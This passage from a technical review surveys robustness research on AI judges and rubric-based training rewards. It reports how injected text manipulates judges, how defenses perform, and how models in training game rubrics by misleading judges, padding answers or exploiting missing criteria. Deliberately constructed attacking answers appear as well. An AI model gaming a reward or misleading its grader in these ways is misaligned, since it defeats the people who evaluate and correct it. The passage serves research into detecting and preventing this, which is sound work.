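The collection does contain the prompts for a better comparison. Six of the nine have an instruction and an output format, lack the requests for an explanation and for the judge's own answer, and cover every combination of role and criteria:

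| | No criteria | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **No role** | Auto-J | ChatEval |
| **Role** | Vanilla, Prometheus 2 | JudgeLM, Skywork |

Running all six on the same judges would give a first estimate of each effect, though the prompts also differ in wording.

### Warnings in the prompt and input filters

A designer can also add text to the prompt to prevent manipulation. Li and colleagues tested three additions: markers around the submitted answer, reminders of the task before and after it, and a warning that some content may try to change the task. They compared these with a stricter separation of instructions from answers, three filters that reject suspicious answers, and re-tokenization, which breaks words into unusual fragments before the judge reads them. Without a defense, manipulations of translations succeeded about 60% of the time in most of these comparisons.

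| Defense | Manipulations that still succeed | Honest grading preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Markers around the answer | 61% | 93% |
| Reminders before and after | 64% | 92% |
| Warning | 62% | 93% |
| Strict separation of instructions and answer | 60% | 84% |
| Filter for improbable text | 28% | 43% |
| The same filter, applied to short stretches | 22% | 40% |
| Language model as a filter | 27% | 67% |
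| Re-tokenization | 17% | 30% |

The last column shows the share of honest answers that a filter lets through or, for the other defenses, how well they preserve the judge's ordinary scores. None of the three prompt additions reduced the success rate. The strict separation lowered it by 6.5 points from a slightly higher starting rate, but the reduction varied too much between language pairs to be reliable.

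The stronger defenses do too much harm to honest grading. The language-model filter has the best overall balance in the study's ranking, but that ranking gives equal weight to successful manipulations and damage to honest grading. If 10 of 1,000 answers contained a manipulation, this filter would, at the reported rates, prevent about three successful manipulations and reject about 330 honest answers. It also needs an extra model call for every answer. A filter like this might be useful for flagging answers for human review, but not for rejecting them automatically.

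### Reward models that output only a number

Many reward models have no grading prompt to improve. They read a question and an answer and output a number. Developers usually train them on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one, so that the scores r₁ and r₂ predict which answer wins:

P(first answer wins) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The model has no written role or criteria, so its standard comes from its training data, including any accidental patterns.

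*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested for such patterns by altering pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typos or changing the format. Accuracy fell both in reward models that output only a number and in models that judge by generating text, often to below the 50% expected from guessing. The number-only model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

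In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every right answer presents its result in one format and every wrong answer in another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, reward models' accuracy fell from more than 95% to as low as 73%, showing that they had relied partly on format. A model trained with such a reward model could learn to use the favored format instead of getting better at mathematics.

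The researchers also trained a reward model to give paraphrases the same score, by minimizing:

(score − human score)² + α(score − score of the paraphrase)²

The first term keeps the score close to the human rating, and the second penalizes different scores for two versions of the same answer. A larger α puts more weight on the second term. The table shows accuracy before and after the alterations:

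| Pairs | Standard training | Training with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% to 78.3% | 90.5% to 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% to 54.1% | 66.4% to 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% to 75.3% | 78.9% to 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% to 65.9% | 84.9% to 69.1% |

The training reduced every drop in accuracy, and it also helped with alterations other than paraphrasing. But the drops are smaller partly because the trained model starts from a lower accuracy. On altered pairs, its accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in three categories and fell by 2 on safety. Wu and colleagues did not target the alterations at any particular model, and they expect targeted ones to do more damage.

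### Comparing reward models with judges that read a rubric

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison between reward models that output only a number and judges that follow written instructions, though it tests accuracy and not resistance to manipulation. It has 1,865 questions, most with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

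Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, used five of its six categories to test two kinds of written guidance. One was a rubric that a model wrote for each question. The other was a reusable procedure for each category, with steps for comparing the answers and principles for particular situations. The table combines their results with the average for the best number-only model over the same five categories:

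| Grader | Guidance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (number only) | None | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 68.3% |
| | Rubric for each question | 68.7% |
| | Reusable procedure | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 57.0% |
| | Rubric for each question | 50.6% |
| | Reusable procedure | 70.5% |

Neither judge came close to the number-only model when using a rubric, but DeepSeek slightly outperformed that model when using a procedure. That comparison uses slightly different test sets because Yue and colleagues set aside 100 questions per category to develop the procedures.

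The rubrics written by DeepSeek raised accuracy on precise instructions by 8 to 12 points across three judges but lowered it on safety by 7 to 20 points. In the failures Yue and colleagues examined, the most common problem was a missing criterion, followed by a criterion that was too rigid or didn't fit the answers.

The model that wrote the procedures saw example questions with the right answers marked, while the rubric writer saw only the question, so the gain may come from the examples rather than from having steps. A procedure based on a benchmark's own examples could also pick up accidental patterns in that benchmark, such as the answer formats in RewardBench. Giving the rubric writer the same examples and testing both kinds of guidance on altered answers would address both problems.

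High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well in training. Malik and colleagues found that results could be much worse when the reward model and the model being trained came from different families, even if the reward model scored well on the benchmark.

Direct evidence that rubrics resist manipulation is scarce. *RubricBench* (2026) argues that breaking vague ideas of quality into checkable requirements leaves a model in training less room to exploit the reward, but does not test this. *RubricReviewer* (2026) tested a system that reviews scientific papers by giving many separate verdicts on specific criteria. Adding manipulative text to the papers raised the system's share of positive verdicts by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 to 6.1 for other systems, and its average rating by 0.02, compared with 0.10 to 1.03.

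The paper credits the separate criteria, but its system also gathers evidence from each paper it reviews before judging, and it differs from the other systems in several ways. The test also used only one fixed piece of text, and RobustJudge's results show how much a defense's success can depend on the manipulation. Comparing the same reviewer with and without its rubric would be more informative.

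### Trained judges, stronger models and checks by code

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges given a reference answer sometimes passed nearly empty responses, and that retraining largely fixed this. Qwen 2.5 7B passed 12.6% of such responses on average before retraining, 1.1% after training on 160,000 graded answers, and 0.1% when the training also included 20,000 examples of empty openings. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training in grading, but the extra examples also cut the highest pass rate for any single response and dataset from 11.5% to 2.9%. The final judge's agreement with people rose from a kappa of 0.80 to 0.90, so it hadn't simply become stricter.

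Changes to the prompt affected this weakness less predictably. Showing the judge only the response and the reference answer, without the question, cut Qwen 2.5 72B's rate from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

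RobustJudge provides less clear evidence for trained judges. JudgeLM-13B, a model trained for grading, had the lowest average attack success rate of ten judges, while GPT-4o had the smallest average distortion in its scores. The original version concluded that judges trained for grading were the most robust, but the revised version concludes that no model family is consistently robust. Models designed for reasoning had no consistent advantage. Training may protect better against the weaknesses its examples cover than against others.

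A stronger judge model helps somewhat. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added harmless padding to answers, which tests length bias more directly than comparing answers of different lengths. Their measure of the bias fell from 0.55 for the small Qwen3 1.7B to about 0.13 for the much more accurate MiniMax models. Extra votes from Qwen3 1.7B added little because its errors were almost the same on every vote. It was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

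Code can do part of the grading when a criterion has a definite answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a trained judge extracts a value from the reply and a fixed check tests it. For the paracetamol reply, the judge would report the recommended gap as zero hours, and code would compare that with the required four. Persuasive text in the reply could not change the comparison, though it might still lead the judge to report the wrong number. A judge would still have to assess qualities such as clarity.

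Replacing the judge with code can make grading worse. Zhao and colleagues tested math-verify, a program that compares answers by fixed rules, on a benchmark of honest answers with known labels. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 94% for both GPT-4o and the retrained 7B judge. Some of the answers were ordinary text, which a program built for mathematics would probably match less reliably.

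A more robust judge also can't fix a bad standard. In 60 test cases from *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), switching between three Claude judges never changed the finding on whether an answer had exploited a flawed rubric, although only ten of those cases involved a successful exploit.

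## Adversarial tests of rubrics used as training rewards

RobustJudge and similar tests try a fixed set of manipulations. A model in training explores much more widely and can come across weaknesses that no tester thought of, even without intending to cheat.

### How a rubric score becomes a reward

Many experiments with rubric rewards use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

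1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. A judge decides which of the rubric's criteria each answer meets.
3. Code turns these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1, the weighted share of criteria met.
4. Code subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the answer's advantage.
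5. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes four replies to the paracetamol question, and all four recommend the same unsafe gap between doses. Each should score 0.5 on the weighted checklist from the section on checklists. If one reply's wording misleads the judge about the gap, that reply scores 0.9. The average is then 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.17, so the misleading reply has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes the misleading wording more common, although all four replies are equally unsafe.

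The model learns to exploit missing criteria in the same way. Rare weaknesses matter too, because one pass through 20,000 questions with 16 answers each gives the model 320,000 chances to hit one.

### Gains from checklist and rubric rewards

Rubric rewards became popular because they worked better than the obvious alternatives. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on requests people had sent to chatbots. For each request, a larger model read answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. It then scored two new answers on each item, with help from code on items a program could check exactly. The researchers trained the smaller model to prefer the answer with the higher weighted score.

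The table compares this with other training signals on two tests of instruction following:

| Source of the training signal | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Same judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Same judge, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |

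The comparison with one overall score is the most informative, because the judge and most of its prompt stayed the same. Training on overall scores made the model worse on both tests, while training on checklists improved it. Some of the checklist's advantage may come from the code. The evidence that checklists work better than reward models is weaker, because ArmoRM nearly matched the checklists on InFoBench and Skywork beat them by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. But checklists were the only signal that improved the model on all five benchmarks.

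Even in these early experiments, some models learned to game the rubric by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer. In response, Viswanathan and colleagues added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly and without padding.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model of the same size on medicine and science. In one experiment they trained it on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

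| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating guided by a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Rating guided by a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written without a reference answer still added 8.1 points to the overall rating, so writing down criteria helped even without outside information. Rubrics that a model wrote from a good answer did about as well as those written by people.

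In the main comparison, the best rubric method beat overall ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o mini judged answers both in training and on HealthBench, so the trained model may partly have learned what GPT-4o mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA Diamond is more convincing because that test is multiple choice.

Human experts have confirmed a benefit from rubric rewards in one field, machine learning. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3 30B to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. Twenty-five experts compared plans for 100 research goals and preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. However, they also found its plans more complicated, and it won only 36% of comparisons on feasibility.

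Rubric rewards can also supplement answer keys. A survey by Chen and colleagues describes a study in which training with both checked answers for closed problems and rubrics for open questions produced a better model than training with either reward alone.

### Undeserved credit from the training judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric score can rise without real improvement. The judge can give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the answer can meet every criterion and still be poor.

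The exploitation rate measures undeserved credit during training of Qwen 2.5 7B, with either GPT-4o mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. The rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three models rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with the stronger models (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
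|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92%, 92% | 15% to 21%, no trend | 19% to 28%, no trend |

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The increase in false credits is better evidence of gaming than their level, because a borderline criterion that the judge credits at some checkpoints and not at others is repeatedly counted as a new credit. Scores on HealthBench, an outside test, support the result. The model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 with GPT-4o mini, but was still rising at the end of training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge.

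This is a reason to be cautious about the results in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used the same weak judge. HealthBench scores rose before they fell, so the gains may be real, but they could depend on when training stops.

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but they were of the same kinds. In 36% of cases the judge accepted part of a compound criterion, in 35% it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted content that was only related. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first kind. A designer could also study such errors by creating them on purpose. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the judge a known bias so they can identify when a model starts to exploit it.

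### High rubric scores and worse answers

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare the medical model's answers from before and after it was trained with gpt-oss-120b. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't.

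On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. These ratings come from AI judges, and the experiment had one training run for each setting. But AI judges tend to favor long answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain their preference for the original model's shorter ones.

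The mix of criteria probably explains this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a topic or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on whether statements were true or on things to leave out. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. This resembles the invented example of the three drafts in the section on statistical arguments, where covering more topics eventually added more false statements than true ones.

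The physicians' criteria in HealthBench also put most of their weight, 76%, on content to include. A higher HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence that answers have improved overall.

The experts' preference for the trained research plans seems to contradict this result, but Goel and colleagues had taken several precautions. They penalized any plan over 750 words, and they counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfied seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. They also used the model from step 100, because after about step 120 the training judge's scores kept rising while those from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer kept up.

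### Rubrics for questions that the evidence can't answer

Testing a rubric by training a model is slow and expensive. *ImpossibleRubrics* instead has a strong model attack the rubric directly. Each of its 169 tasks demands a definite conclusion that the supplied documents don't support. The test has four steps:

1. A model reads the question and documents and writes a rubric. Its instructions don't mention that the question may be unanswerable.
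2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to get the highest possible score.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 applies the rubric literally to this answer and to an honest one.
4. Claude Opus 5, as verifier, checks the attacking answer against a certificate, which lists what the documents do and don't allow an answer to claim.

An attack succeeds if the attacking answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. For example, one task requires an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit for answering 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved no effect. The attacking answer scored 100 and the honest one scored 36.

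The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the 150 tasks used for the main comparison, and on 45 hard tasks where at least two of three reference writers had already failed:

| Rubric writer | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 71% |
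| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 82% |
| Generic rubric rewarding decisive, well-cited answers | | 64% |
| Reference rubric based on the certificate | | 0% |

Newer and larger models generally wrote better rubrics, but small differences in the table mean little. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of those tasks, attacks succeeded against some of its rubrics and failed against others.

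The certificates draw on retrieved sources. An automated audit checked each one, and one of the researchers then inspected and revised them all. The reference rubrics turn each certificate into criteria. The 0% result shows that a rubric can reward honesty on these tasks, but the setup partly guarantees that result, because the verifier checks answers against the same certificate.

A missing instruction doesn't explain most of the failures. When the researchers added a sentence telling three of the writers to reward faithful use of the evidence, the success rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Chance could easily explain the first two drops.

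The rates also depend heavily on the verifier. With the same 45 rubrics and attacking answers, the attacks succeeded 33% of the time with Claude Opus 5 as the verifier, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are good evidence that models write exploitable rubrics, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

The rubrics were useful under weaker pressure. In another test on 18 hard tasks, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five answers, and the judge picked the one with the highest rubric score. The chosen answer violated the certificate on 28% of tasks, compared with 44% for a random choice. Whenever the chosen answer violated the certificate, none of the five answers was honest. The pressure in training is between that of the two tests, since the model doesn't see the rubric but gets far more than five attempts.

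### Attacking and repairing rubrics before training

If a model can find an answer that exploits a rubric, the designer can use that answer to fix the rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this in a system called RubricArmor:

1. One model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion while seriously failing the task.
2. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious.
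3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, the original rubric checks only whether the answer names the capital of France, so an answer that says Paris is in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

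The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. They also used them to train three small models on 2,000 requests. The last three columns show how often each trained model's answers beat a reference model's on AlpacaEval, after an adjustment for length:

| Rubrics | Accuracy on pairs | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
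| Written directly | 70.1% | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| ChasingTail, the best existing method | 74.0% | 22.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

Across several benchmarks, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Its gains over existing methods were modest, especially for Qwen3 4B, the strongest of the three models.

The deliberately bad answers seem to help. Accuracy on pairs was lower without them, at 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults without writing an answer and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate faults. The repairs added few criteria, raising the average on one benchmark from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came mostly from better wording.

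The evidence that these repairs prevent gaming is indirect. Some models trained with other rubrics scored well mainly by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers, and RubricArmor kept its lead after adjustments for length and formatting. But GPT-4.1 mini judged the training answers and the closely related GPT-4.1 judged the results, so the trained models may have learned preferences that the two judges share. By default, one model also served as the attacker, second judge, repairer and reviewer, and it can't repair a fault it doesn't recognize.

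A round with a successful attack takes at least six model calls, so a rubric repaired in all seven rounds needs at least 42 calls, while a rubric written directly needs one. Repair stopped early for more than half of the rubrics. The designer makes these calls once per question, before training starts.

### Criteria as targets

Explicit criteria make this kind of repair possible. In the ivermectin case, a designer can find and delete the line that rewards 0.0%, whereas a single overall score has no such line to correct. But the attacker also learned exactly what to write from that same line.

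*ImpossibleRubrics* suggests that specific criteria can guide an attack, because seven of the eleven writers did no better than the generic rubric on the hard tasks. However, the reference rubrics were also specific and no attack succeeded against them, so the greater danger is probably a criterion that is both specific and wrong.

Hiding the rubric from the model during training, as is usually done with rubric rewards, offers limited protection because the model still learns the criteria from its scores. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by having the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculating how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. As training went on, the model increasingly wrote as if it could see the rubric.

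This measure also closely tracked the stronger judges' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. A designer could use it to decide when to stop training without running the stronger judges.

### Changing the criteria during training

Another option is to change which criteria count. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ignored a random part of each rubric at every training step, using the same remaining criteria for all answers to a question. GPT-4o mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results against full rubrics on different questions. The table shows Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model:

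| Criteria ignored | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average late in training | Science: best score | Science: average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Rotating the criteria reduced the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the late average was still more than 12 points below the best score at either setting. The best scores differed little, so a designer who stopped training at the right time would gain much less from rotation. Using Claude to find that time is expensive, since Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

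On average, rotation doesn't change what the reward favors. It makes the reward less predictable for answers that depend on a single criterion. If an answer's lead over its group comes from criteria with contributions cₖ, and each criterion is dropped independently with probability f, the lead has these properties:

average = (1 − f) · Σcₖ

variance = f(1 − f) · Σcₖ²

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The extra noise may make a model slower to learn tricks that exploit a single criterion, though Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

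Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one can keep rewarding a trick after the other is dropped. With f = 0.5, two duplicates are both dropped a quarter of the time if the code drops them independently, but half the time if it treats them as one. Dropping similar criteria together gave better results in both subjects and at all three model sizes. Such duplicates are probably common, since Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, removed up to three criteria at random from the rubrics used to train a reward model, and its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points.

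Dropping too many criteria also hurt results. In medicine, ignoring 60% of them did slightly worse than ignoring none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse still, perhaps because more of the reward then depended on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

### Adding overall criteria

Gunjal and colleagues found that using one generic rubric for every question trained a worse model than using specific rubrics. Goel and colleagues found a large benefit from combining specific criteria with general guidelines. In their tests, a smaller model's plans met 29.7% of criteria after training with both, 20.9% with the guidelines alone and 19.8% with the specific criteria alone.

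The judge can also read the rubric and then give one overall rating. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, this trained a better model than a fixed weighted sum did. That result goes against the clinical evidence for formulas, but the researchers chose the weights by hand, and other weights might have done better. The comparison also didn't measure which reward was easier to game.

An overall judgment may be most useful as a check on training rather than as the reward. Judges without a rubric detected the decline that the rubric scores did not show, so a designer could check such a judge's ratings periodically and stop training when they fall. Using those ratings as the reward would subject them to the same optimization pressure as the rubric scores.

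### Role-instructed judges under training pressure

None of these experiments varies the judge's role. Mahmoud and colleagues told every judge, at the start of its grading prompt, that it was an expert evaluator. The trained model still exploited GPT-4o mini, but without a run that omits the role, nobody can tell whether the role helped at all. Fu and colleagues trained a model with rubrics written from five roles, but didn't assign those roles to the judge.

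A direct test would train the same model with the same judge and rubric, with and without a role in the judge's prompt, and compare exploitation rates over several runs. A role that only makes the judge stricter may achieve little. If "You are a strict expert reviewer" lowers every answer's score by 0.2, the average that GRPO subtracts also falls by 0.2, so every advantage stays the same. The role would change what the model learns only if it changed how the judge scores some answers relative to others.
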